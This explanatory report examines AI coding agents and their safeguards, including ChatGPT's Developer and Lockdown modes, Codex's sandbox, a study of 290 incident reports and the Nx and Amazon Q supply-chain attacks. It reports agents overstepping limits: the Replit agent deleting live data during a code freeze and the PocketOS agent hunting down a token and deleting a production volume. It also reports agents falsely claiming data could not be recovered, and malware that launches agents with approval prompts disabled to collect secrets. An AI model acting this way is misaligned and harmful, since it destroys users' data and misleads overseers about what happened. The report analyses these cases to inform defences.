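Developer Mode, introduced in autumn 2025, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. The developer connects ChatGPT to an MCP server, a program that offers it tools, such as one for looking up a customer record and another for changing it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's built-in tools had mainly read or fetched data until then. Developer Mode let custom tools write data as well.

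OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes the mode as "powerful but dangerous" and says it is for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely. It warns them about prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. Ordinary users have some protection from malicious servers because OpenAI reviews the apps in its approved registry before offering them. Developer mode lets developers connect any app, including custom apps that OpenAI does not verify, so they don't have the same protection.

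Confirmation prompts make up for some of this. According to the September 2026 version of the guide, ChatGPT asks for confirmation by default before every write action, and the user can inspect exactly what it is about to send. ChatGPT assumes a tool can write unless the server marks it as read-only. This errs towards asking, but whoever built the server decides how to mark the tool. Users can have ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, though OpenAI recommends this only for applications the user knows and trusts.

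Companies get a wider choice of settings. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists permissions that range from asking every time to allowing every action. One setting in between automatically approves actions that ChatGPT classifies as low-risk. OpenAI offers the most permissive setting only for individual apps, not in the standard menu for a whole workspace.

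OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* explains that only workspace owners and administrators may add custom tools, which keeps other staff from adding unvetted ones by accident. Enterprise and Edu administrators can now extend the permission to selected members. When an administrator publishes a connection, ChatGPT keeps a fixed copy of the server's list of tools, and later changes to the list have no effect until an administrator reviews them. Colleagues therefore receive a tested tool, but the person who tested it had to connect to it while it was still untested.

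### Whether the two modes still exclude each other

Two press reports from June 2026 agree that they did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* adds that turning on one mode turned off the other. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* no longer mentioned Developer Mode by late October, and the early December version doesn't either.

The most likely reason is that people no longer have to turn on Developer Mode to connect tools, so a rule about it would mean little to them. In September, users still had to turn it on before they could add a server. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* that this was no longer necessary. Users now add the server directly, read a risk warning and tick a box to confirm they understand it. OpenAI gave the same instructions in *Connect and test your plugin* in late November.

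As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page no longer contains the rule that the two modes exclude each other, but someone with a personal account probably still can't use a custom server in a locked chat. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode still blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with the mode's protections, and a custom server is an outside service. In a managed workspace, whether someone can use a custom server depends on what the administrator has allowed.

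OpenAI's documents also differ on what individuals can connect. According to the September guide, Plus and Pro subscribers can use the full mode, but the October help page lists write access only for business and education customers and read access for Pro users. Even read access is risky if the server is malicious, because ChatGPT has to send it a query.

### Labels that inform and block nothing

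OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels together with Lockdown Mode. The labels mark functions with risks that OpenAI thinks the industry's security measures don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. In June 2026 the label appeared at the top of OpenAI's page *ChatGPT Developer mode*. In Codex, it appears beside the setting that gives the agent network access, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when to allow access. OpenAI says it will remove a label once it thinks the risk has been reduced enough.

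The label itself prevents nothing. OpenAI reasons that some users may be comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves. When Developer Mode first appeared, Willison doubted that warnings would be enough. In a comment on meetpateltech's thread *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, he predicted that most people experimenting with such tools wouldn't understand how prompt injection works. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports his doubt about warnings, but only for prompts that appear in the middle of a task. A label on a settings page may well do better, since the user has stopped to make a decision. But the label appears only on that page, so it doesn't warn the user while the agent is working with network access on.

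Labelled functions also fall outside OpenAI's standard warranties for its generally available services, according to the company's *Elevated Risk labels*. A developer who turns on network access in Codex may therefore lose some legal protection as well as technical protection. The legal loss is perhaps clearer than the exclusion from Lockdown Mode, since users of generally available functions have those warranties by default.

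### Codex's own limits

OpenAI explains that Codex is a separate view inside the ChatGPT desktop app. Lockdown Mode's limits don't apply in Codex, though someone who has turned the mode on could reasonably assume they do. Codex has its own limits, some of which closely resemble those of Lockdown Mode.

| | Lockdown Mode on a personal account | Codex defaults on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The user turns it on | It applies from the start |
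| Web search | Cached pages | Cached pages |
| Other connections | Blocked or limited | Blocked for commands until the user approves |
| Changes to data | No app write actions that conflict with the mode | Free inside the project folder, with approval elsewhere |
| Way out | Turn it off for one chat or for the account | Approve a request or change the settings |

OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the boundary also applies to programs the agent starts, so the agent can't escape it by having another program make the connection. Within the project folder, the agent can't change Codex's settings or the project's version history. However, Codex can read more than it can change. Users can block its access to files that hold credentials, but they have to set this up themselves.

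A developer who keeps Codex's default settings has more restricted network access than someone using ChatGPT's normal settings, which allow live browsing. This counts against the claim that power users are the least protected. The developer is more exposed to file damage, though, because Codex can edit and delete files on the user's machine and an ordinary chat can't.

Codex's boundary is also easier to open in the middle of a task. When the agent needs the network, it pauses to request the user's approval. An agent compromised by a prompt injection can do the same, and its request may look like any other. Canvas under Lockdown Mode makes no such request. The user has to decide unprompted to turn the mode off, though this takes only a couple of clicks for a single chat. Given how readily people approve prompts in Claude Code, a boundary that the agent can ask the user to open offers a weaker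 guarantee.

Codex users can send these approval requests to Auto-review instead. It examines only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or using a blocked connection. Actions within those limits run without review. OpenAI has it refuse critical-risk actions and require sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones.

Protection drops more when a developer changes the defaults. Turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted outbound access unless the developer also turns on a separate filter, off by default, that limits them to chosen sites. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and switches web search from cached pages to live ones. In the Trajectory Labs test, injections against Codex succeeded more than three times as often with full access as with Auto-review.

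Some developers have a good reason to use full access, because Codex's sandbox may not work inside a container, an isolated environment that many teams use for development. In that case, OpenAI suggests using the container as the boundary, which protects the rest of the machine. But a malicious project can still steal whatever is in the container, including the Codex credentials, and OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for code the developer trusts.

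### When safety means giving up the function

Lockdown Mode is off by default, and both ordinary users and developers can turn it on for their own ChatGPT conversations. It can't protect people who need the features it removes, whatever their profession. A lawyer who wants Deep Research to compare a confidential contract with recent court decisions has the same problem as a programmer who wants to connect a database.

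A user can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the work. The lawyer could discuss the contract in a locked chat and research the decisions in an unlocked one that never contains the contract. Lockdown Mode leaves memory on, though, so details from the first chat might reach the second unless the lawyer turns memory off. Other jobs can't be divided, such as reading customers' emails and updating their records, because the assistant needs private data, untrusted text and an outgoing connection at once.

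Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who recommends Lockdown Mode to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. Many developers fit that description because their machines hold credentials for other people's systems. The security teams for whom OpenAI first designed the mode are also likely to use coding agents and custom tools, which it does not cover.

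Codex lets a developer list the sites a task requires and block the rest, so with some effort they can keep a needed function and much of the protection. Lockdown Mode gives personal users no comparable list. Someone who connects a custom server to a personal ChatGPT account is worse off, because OpenAI hasn't reviewed the server and Lockdown Mode would probably block it. To use the server, they have to rely on a risk warning, the model's own resistance to attack and any confirmation prompts that appear.

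## Deleted databases and files: Replit, PocketOS and a study of 290 reports

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop attackers, but an agent can destroy data without one. This happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was trying out Replit, an online platform whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language.

### The code freeze at Replit

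Fortune reconstructed the incident from Lemkin's social media posts. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which barred changes to the production system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known the recovery options.

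The false answer could have made the loss permanent, since a user who believed it would have had no reason to keep trying to recover the data. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI would not have prevented what happened, but that he would have challenged what the agent told him.

The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. With the databases separated, an agent that ignores a freeze can still ruin the development database but can't reach the customer's live records.

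Lemkin doesn't seem to have switched off any safeguard to get more out of the agent. Replit ran the platform, and the missing separation was a gap in the product's basic design rather than in an advanced mode, so it presumably affected beginners as much as experts. An agent with access to live data was more dangerous than a chat window, but the case supports only part of the claim that power users are the least protected.

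### The token that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

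The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, it found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which was stored on that volume.

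Accounts differ on how the agent got the token. In a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions. But according to Crane and Railway's own technical post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the agent found the token by itself. Abdelwahab wrote that it was a long-lived token stored on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete data.

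Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, though he admitted that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane seems to have been wrong that every token is all-powerful, but he also complained that tokens could not be limited by operation. As Railway describes them, its narrower tokens restrict where they can be used, but apparently not what they can do there. A token confined to the test environment would have kept the agent away from production, but one made for managing the live system's domains could probably still have deleted the live volume.

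### What PocketOS got back

At first, Crane believed the backups were gone too, because wiping a volume deletes its backups, according to Railway's documentation. He restored a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived that Saturday to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

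Railway keeps offsite copies of data for disasters such as hardware failure. It used them on Sunday evening, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. That article also reports that a three-month gap remained in the data, but this probably describes Saturday's temporary restoration. Railway states that the customer has all of its data back, and Leib reports that Crane confirmed the recovery and said it took 30 minutes once Cooper had stepped in. Crane couldn't restore the offsite copies himself, so PocketOS's customers went about two days without the data.

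Before the incident, users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway had built the API for developers writing scripts, who expect a command to run when they send it. Within a week of the incident, Railway extended the delay to API deletions, as announced in its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It now also delays the deletion of backups.

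This difference is the strongest support for the claim in any of these incidents. Railway protected people who used its ordinary interface but not those who worked through code, even though the action had the same consequences either way. The company was able to add the missing protection within days.

### The dispute over blame

Many readers blamed Crane. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, accused him of shifting responsibility for his own decisions onto software. A commenter on Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database* called him negligent for not having backups, and another said he hadn't taken the time to understand his own infrastructure. Baba Aissa (2026) told French readers in the headline of *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that people online had decided against him. The criticism is partly fair, because Crane had left a powerful token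 in a file and the newest backup he could restore on his own was three months old.

Others divided the blame. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticised both Railway for issuing such a powerful token and Crane for storing it. Railway's customers had a similar discussion in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread that sungkhum started. One customer thought people would be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file, but also wanted keys with narrower permissions.

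Crane put most of the blame on Railway and Cursor. He pointed out that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop an agent from altering or destroying production environments. He also cited a bug that a Cursor employee had acknowledged in December 2025, after an agent in planning mode kept running commands despite being told by the user not to run anything. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor asked for approval before the deletion, or whether anyone had turned off such prompts, so it is hard to tell whether he had given up a protection or never had one. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive's article appeared.

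Crane postponed the question of Anthropic's responsibility. The model took a destructive step that nobody had requested, based on a guess, and searched for a credential to do it with. Anthropic's internal log includes a case in which an agent also searched for other tokens after a failed login, so the company knew of this kind of behaviour. But it had no control over which tokens were on Crane's machine or what Railway would let them do.

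Crane emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. Alvim objected that a language model can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard. That comparison goes too far, since the agent could read back what it had done and compare it with its rules. But its explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model produces such explanations afterwards, on request. Lemkin's agent also described its failure fluently, but it was wrong about whether he could recover his data.

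The agent quoted a rule that forbids destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume through a web request went against the purpose of this rule, but the rule didn't cover it because it isn't a Git command.

O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* argues that AI amplifies familiar weaknesses, in this case a token with too much access and no expiry date. A person would have made the same mistakes more slowly and might have noticed partway through. The article argues against Crane's demand that Railway's API require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, because APIs exist for automation, and customers who want a human check have to build it themselves. It also argues that a narrower token might not have been enough, since an agent can search for one with more access.

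Railway's 48-hour delay largely avoids the disagreement about confirmation, because scripts still run without waiting for anyone and the owner has two days to notice a mistake. The delay also makes blame less important, because it protects careless and careful customers alike. Even if Crane was negligent, the rental firms whose bookings disappeared had no say in where he kept his tokens.

### The study of 290 reports

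These two cases became famous, so they are a poor guide to how agents usually cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports in which coding agents misused file access or could have done so. "YOLO mode" is a common nickname for working without permission prompts.

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 290, 205 came from GitHub's issue trackers, where users report faults to a program's developers, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of security flaws. They cover 13 agent frameworks, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and GitHub Copilot for 28. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

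Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

The study attributed the incidents to the model, the framework and the user. One report can have several causes, so the counts add up to more than 290.

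| Role | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Framework | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), policies that didn't suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval prompts that didn't show the effect (31) |

In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the task, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde, which is also the shorthand for a user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead.

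The framework was a cause in three quarters of the reports. In 77 of them, a restriction covered the framework's own tools for reading and editing files but not shell commands, so the agent could still read or edit the files through the shell. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports because they check the text of a command rather than what it does. For example, blocking the usual delete command does not stop an agent from deleting the same file with a short program.

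Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, or 28%. In these cases users had switched off a protection, usually because of approval fatigue, which supports the claim that users of powerful modes get hurt because they gave protections up. But guardrails that were on failed in nearly twice as many reports, which counts against that claim.

However, the comparison somewhat overstates the framework's share. Most of the reports come from issue trackers, where people ask developers to fix a program, so they describe what is wrong with the program. Few people file a report to say they clicked through a warning. Most of the 83 weaknesses probably also concern the framework, since a flawed guardrail can be reported before it has harmed anyone.

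In the 207 confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, the most common consequence was overwritten data (44%), followed by deletions (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). The damage went beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false statements about the harm in 11%, as Lemkin's agent did. Where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data in 40% of cases.

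### A file system that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues argue that neither the agent nor the user can reliably tell from a command what it will do to files. The file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, registers every change directly. They built a Linux file system called YoloFS, which shows the effects of each command and can undo them.

When an agent deletes or edits a file under YoloFS, the original stays untouched. YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the files as if the change had been made. After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, altered or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The agent can't commit its own changes, so the user reviews those that remain at the end and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

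Undoing an agent's actions doesn't help once it has read a secret, so YoloFS pauses when a command tries to open a file the user hasn't made a decision about, and asks whether to allow it. The user's answer can become a rule for that file that applies to any later command.

The researchers first tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code-formatting script that also deleted documentation. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the same model noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task. One script copied the project's source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original, and Claude took this for ordinary behaviour during a release.

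The researchers count all 11 as cases in which YoloFS prevented harm, because the three accepted changes were still waiting for the user's review. The real files were unharmed at that point, but no human users took part, and a tired user might well commit the changes. The researchers were stricter with Codex, which asked for permission to leave its sandbox in every task. They didn't count this as success because its prompt showed only the command. A list of deleted files gives the user much more information than a command does, though neither helps someone who doesn't read it.

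They also ran 112 routine file tasks to measure how often each system interrupts the user. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 98% without it, and average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so its sandbox was just as convenient for simple work. The main advantage of YoloFS is in dealing with hidden damage, and the evidence for that comes from 11 projects of at most 41 lines of code. In a large project, a single command may legitimately change hundreds of files, which would make an unwanted deletion harder to notice.

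YoloFS would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the database was on Railway's servers rather than in a local file. It might have stopped the agent from reading the token, but only if the token was outside the project folder, since YoloFS normally allows access to files in that folder.

### Why public reports give no rate of harm

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how often agents caused harm and how often people used them. Public reports provide neither number. Claude Code has the most reports in the study, but it may have had more users, or users more inclined to write to its issue tracker. If two tools each had 100 reports, but one had run a million sessions and the other ten million, their rates of reported harm would differ tenfold.

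The reports also miss an unknown share of accidents. A developer who loses an hour's work and restores it from version control has little reason to tell anyone, so data is probably unrecoverable in fewer than the 40% of cases found in the reports. An employer may also prefer to keep an accident quiet. Some harm goes unnoticed, and in 8% of the cases where the reports showed whether the user knew, the user never found out. Those cases are public only because security researchers described them.

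For the same reason, the study can't show how much more dangerous it is to work without approval prompts. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in bypass mode. The similarity is probably a coincidence, and it doesn't show that bypass mode adds little risk. The reports cover 13 frameworks over two years, many describe no actual harm, and some may omit the user's approval settings.

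The study is still useful for learning how protections fail. One well-documented case proves that an agent can get around a filter, and 52 such cases make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one product.

### Lost files on personal computers

Another case became public in September 2026, after the last of the study's reports. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post is no longer online, and the news reports all appear to be based on it, so the details depend on one person's account.

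The developer was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to work on copies and leave the original files alone. It completed ten repair tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which are folder-like links that in this case pointed to the working files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent cleaned up the test environment with a script it had written, and the script followed the junctions and deleted what it found there. It deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to remove about 7,300.

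The project's Git repository was damaged too. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents needed to restore the files were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The criticism was fair, but the developer did have version control, which many people would have considered a backup. It couldn't restore the files because the history was on the same machine, where the agent could delete it.

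Newer models still make such mistakes. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, describes a model that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

The agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, also deleted files belonging to a photographer with no programming background. Such users work in a mode with wide access because it came with the tool that could do what they wanted, and they may never have thought of themselves as advanced users. They can easily dismiss a warning addressed to developers as meant for someone else, or accept it without understanding it. Abdelwahab similarly observes that many Railway customers now arrive through an agent, with a much wider range of experience than the platform's designers expected.

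This weakens the argument that users are to blame for their losses. Crane's critics could expect the founder of a software company to know about tokens and offsite backups, but they could not reasonably expect the same of a photographer. A product that is safe only for people with a developer's habits needs to protect everyone else by default.

### Instructions and technical limits

An instruction not to do something is part of the text the model uses to choose its next step, so it makes the forbidden action less likely but still possible. A technical limit, such as a read-only file or a separate database, stops the action whatever the model decides. Crane made this distinction when he called the rules in an agent's prompt "advisory, not enforcing".

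Instructions failed in 56 of the 290 reports. In 38, the agent had the instruction and ignored it. One agent explained that it gets focused on the problem and skips checking the rules. In 28, the framework had dropped the instruction while condensing a long session, so even an obedient model could not have followed it.

An agent can also break an instruction while apparently trying to follow it. The agent that deleted 48,218 files was working on a copy, as its user had asked, and mistook pointers to the originals for part of that copy. The PocketOS agent, by its own later explanation, guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. Training a model to obey more reliably does little to prevent such errors, because the model is wrong about the facts. In the first case, if the agent had had read-only access to the originals, the deletion would have failed despite the mistake.

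Some technical controls are not limits in this sense. A filter that blocks certain commands doesn't depend on human attention, but an agent can often reach the same result with a command that isn't on the list. A reliable control has to block the result itself, whichever command the agent uses, as Replit's separation of databases does.

Limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Sandboxes blocked software tests and builds in some of the study's reports, and repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

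When people have to let an agent delete data, the best protection is probably a way to undo the deletion. Users then don't have to predict which command will go wrong, but the agent must not be able to delete the copies needed for recovery. Crane's token gave no access to Railway's offsite copies, and PocketOS recovered its database. The stock-options developer kept the Git history on the same computer as the files, and the agent's script deleted both.

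## Attacks through developers' own tools: Amazon Q and Nx

No outsider took part in the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. In other cases, attackers have tried to use the agents on developers' machines, reaching them through software the developers had chosen to install. In this kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a product or component that many people install, and the normal distribution system delivers it, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each machine separately.

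Most software relies on packages, which are components that developers download from public registries such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Code editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) have marketplaces for extensions, many of which update automatically. Packages and extensions can run code with the developer's permissions. An attacker who steals the credential for publishing a popular package or extension can reach thousands of machines within hours, even if the developers using them do nothing unusual.

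### Why attackers want a developer's machine

An attack on GitHub in May 2026 shows how much an attacker can gain by compromising one machine. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that a tampered VS Code extension compromised an employee's device. The attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories, which GitHub found broadly consistent with its investigation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identified the extension as Nx Console, a companion to the software-building tool Nx.

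Hsu's *Postmortem* describes the incident from the Nx side. The malicious version was available for less than 20 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and about 36 minutes on another, Open VSX. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm, along with private keys for servers and the contents of the developer's password manager if it was unlocked. Hsu doesn't mention any use of an AI agent, so a developer's machine is a valuable target even without one.

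A coding agent makes the machine more attractive to attackers because it adds credentials, such as keys for paid AI services, and can search files and run commands on request. John Cranney of Secure Code Warrior told Fortune that every new input to such a tool adds another possible route for prompt injection. But malware that is already running on the machine can start the agent directly instead of hiding instructions in a web page, and the agent can't reliably distinguish the malware's request from its owner's.

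### The Amazon Q release

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. In July 2025, an outsider added malicious code to its VS Code extension, and the code went out in an official release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to a GitHub token in the extension's build system that had too much access. The outsider used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process included the code automatically.

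The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent when the extension started, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A syntax error made the call fail. AWS concluded from its own inspection that the code had not changed AWS services or customers' environments. The repository was public, so outsiders could also examine the code.

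AWS changed its description of the incident within two days. According to a repost of the first version of the bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS said that security researchers had reported an attempted code modification and that it had not affected any end users. In the 25 July version, AWS acknowledged that customers had received the code. This is consistent with AWS's statement that nobody suffered damage, but "attempted" was misleading, because AWS had already shipped the code.

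The public learned of the incident largely through the news site 404 Media. The attacker had contacted the site to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", according to the security site BeyondMachines. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one. It advised customers to remove the old version even though the malicious code in it could not run. Its bulletin doesn't give the number of installations, so readers can't tell from it how many people working malicious code would have reached.

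An experienced developer and a beginner would have received the same update, and neither had any reason to distrust it. Amazon lacked adequate controls on the token's access and on the review of code before release. A working version of the attack would have put people with Amazon Q's command-line agent installed at risk, largely regardless of their skill or caution.

### The Nx packages that looked for AI tools

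A month later, an attack on Nx, which had about six million installs a week, did cause harm. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that attackers stole Nx's npm publishing token and released malicious versions of several packages on 26 August 2025. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours.

The theft began with an ordinary programming flaw. An automated check on proposed code changes could run text in a proposal's title as commands, and anyone could submit a proposal. The check also had permission to change the repository, because Nx still used an old GitHub default. GitHub had made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories. The attackers used that access to get into the publishing process and take the token.

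The malicious packages ran a script as soon as they were installed. The script collected credentials directly and looked for three AI command-line tools: Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to search for files likely to contain secrets. It then published what it had gathered in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account.

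Two security firms examined the leaked data. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, draws on data from over a thousand victims. GitGuardian (2025), which searches GitHub for exposed credentials, did its own count.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the first leak | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with a secret |
| Distinct secrets in the first leak | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About 50% | 33% |
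| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

The firms roughly agree on the number of secrets but differ more on the second stage, when the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public on 28 August. Wiz attributed these repositories to at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian found nearly 83,000 more secrets in the repositories, of which about 11,000 still worked.

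Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. GitHub later revoked many of the tokens, and the share still valid fell to about 5%. Wiz also notified more than 50 organisations directly, most of which had not known they were affected. The evidence was often in an employee's personal GitHub account, which the employer's monitoring didn't cover.

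### How far the AI tools complied

GitGuardian found that on 366 systems where the malware targeted an AI tool, only 95 tools, or 26%, produced the list of files the attackers requested. Some of the others explicitly refused to help collect credentials.

Refusals account for only part of the remaining 74%. In Wiz's analysis, Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, Amazon Q behaved similarly because it runs on Claude models, and Gemini refused less often. Many attempts failed for other reasons. Some users had no credit left or had not set up their tools correctly, and almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts ran into its default restriction to the project folder. In many other cases, the agent searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

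One common obstacle was Claude Code's one-time warning about bypass mode, which stopped some of the malware's requests because nobody had accepted it yet. Developers who already used bypass mode had presumably accepted the warning, which removed this obstacle. This part of the Nx case most directly supports the claim about power users, though Wiz doesn't report how many victims it applied to.

For everyone else, keeping permission prompts on in their own sessions and reading them carefully gave no protection, because the malware chose the mode for the session it started. Gemini's folder restriction was more useful because it could still apply with the prompts off. Model training also helped, but unreliably, since the same model accepted some of these requests and refused others.

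### What the agents added to the harm

Most of the damage at Nx would have happened without any AI tool. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files the agents helped steal. The malware's conventional code stole most of the 2,000 or more secrets in the first leak. It also stole the GitHub tokens that led to the exposure of the private repositories, probably the greatest harm. At least half of the victims had no AI tool installed, and they lost their tokens in the same way.

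Although the agents contributed little, Wiz explains that an agent can make malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also less consistent, because more things have to go right. The results come from the tools of August 2025. More capable agents might find more, while better training and stricter defaults might lead to more failures, so the figure of 100 secrets is a poor basis for predicting later attacks.

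The 2026 attack on Nx Console was an ordinary credential theft, but it led to the loss of thousands of GitHub's internal repositories. It began on 11 May, when a contributor to Nx installed a malicious package from another project, TanStack. The malware used the contributor's GitHub token within 74 seconds. A week later, the attacker published an altered version of the Nx Console extension under the contributor's name.

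Hsu traces this to protections that existed but weren't in effect where they were needed. The repository the contributor was working in had a rule against installing packages less than seven days old, and the malicious one was 77 minutes old. But the installed version of the package manager, the program that downloads packages, was too old to support the rule and ignored it without warning. After the 2025 attack, Nx had started requiring a second person to approve releases of its main packages, but it hadn't extended this requirement to Nx Console. Nx also had a practice of keeping GitHub tokens in a password manager, but nobody had checked that this was done on the contributor's machine.

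These people were poorly protected because of their position in the supply chain, not because of the mode of an AI system. A developer who never used AI could have installed Nx Console, while an accountant with a chat subscription wouldn't have. The Nx cases are therefore better evidence that developers are an exposed group than that powerful AI modes make them so.

### Two confirmed cases from February 2026

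Six months later, attackers tried the method used at Nx again, this time on a VS Code extension for Trivy, a tool that searches software for security flaws. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms that a version distributed through Open VSX contained code designed to use a local AI coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information. The entry lists one affected version, while van der Zee and Burckhardt's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* lists two. According to their analysis for the security firm Socket, the code started AI assistants in highly permissive modes when a developer opened a project.

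The extension was available for about 34 hours, according to the technology blogger Robert. Nobody has found a public repository containing data stolen this way, although the code was designed to create one. That suggests the attack achieved little, but it doesn't rule out that some data was stolen. GitHub gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The score reflects what such code could do, so it isn't evidence of actual harm.

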